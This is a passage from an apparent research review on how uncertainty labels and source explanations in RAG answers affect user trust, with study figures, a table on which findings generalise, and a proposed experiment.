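Systems that express doubt in the answer itself can do so even more often. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested extensions that make a RAG system more careful when its context is incomplete. With one extension, a GPT model failed to answer 24 of 30 questions confidently when the context was incomplete, compared with 11 for ordinary RAG. But it also failed to answer 18 of 30 confidently when the context was relevant, compared with 8. Readers of that system would see a hedge most of the time in both cases, so they could learn little from any single hedge.

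The study of gig drivers is better suited to measuring habituation because it examined uncertainty displays over time and in real work. Drivers find out what a time slot paid, so they can learn whether the display was worth their attention. But an employee who wrongly believes that ten days of leave carry over may not find out until the next year.

Once readers are used to warnings, they may assume that the system has verified any answer without one. In the earlier example, 30 of the 750 unlabelled answers were wrong, and extra trust in those would offset some of the benefit of the labels. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the rise in agreement after Villavicencio and colleagues shaded individual words.

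### Labels triggered by unstable retrieval

None of these experiments tests a label that appears because retrieval was unstable. Some of the findings should apply to one anyway, while others depend on conditions that a retrieval check changes:

| Finding | Likely to apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wording affects reliance | Yes | Readers react to the words, whatever triggered them |
| Citations raise trust | Yes | RAG answers contain the same kind of citation |
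| A low-confidence label lowers ratings of right and wrong answers equally | Not necessarily | The labels were random, and a useful check would label more wrong answers |
| Sources reduce agreement with wrong answers | Only if the sources are right | An outdated or planted passage supports the wrong answer |
| A visible contradiction reduces agreement with a wrong answer | Unclear | Readers may be unable to tell which passage to believe |

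There is some evidence that accurate information about an answer's support can help people choose between answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of RAG answers, one of them objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. People chose the better answer significantly more often when they also saw an explanation of its sources, its factual grounding or how much of the relevant information it covered. Their choices also depended on how clear and practical the answers were and on what they already knew.

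An employee normally sees only one answer, so she cannot compare it with another. She also has to decide whether to act on it, which is harder than deciding which of two answers looks better. To find out whether the retrieval check helps her, researchers would have to show some people labels triggered by the check and others the same number of labels placed at random, then compare their final decisions. The system would also have to be correct about as often as it is in daily use, because a label that helps when half the answers are wrong may not help when only a tenth are.
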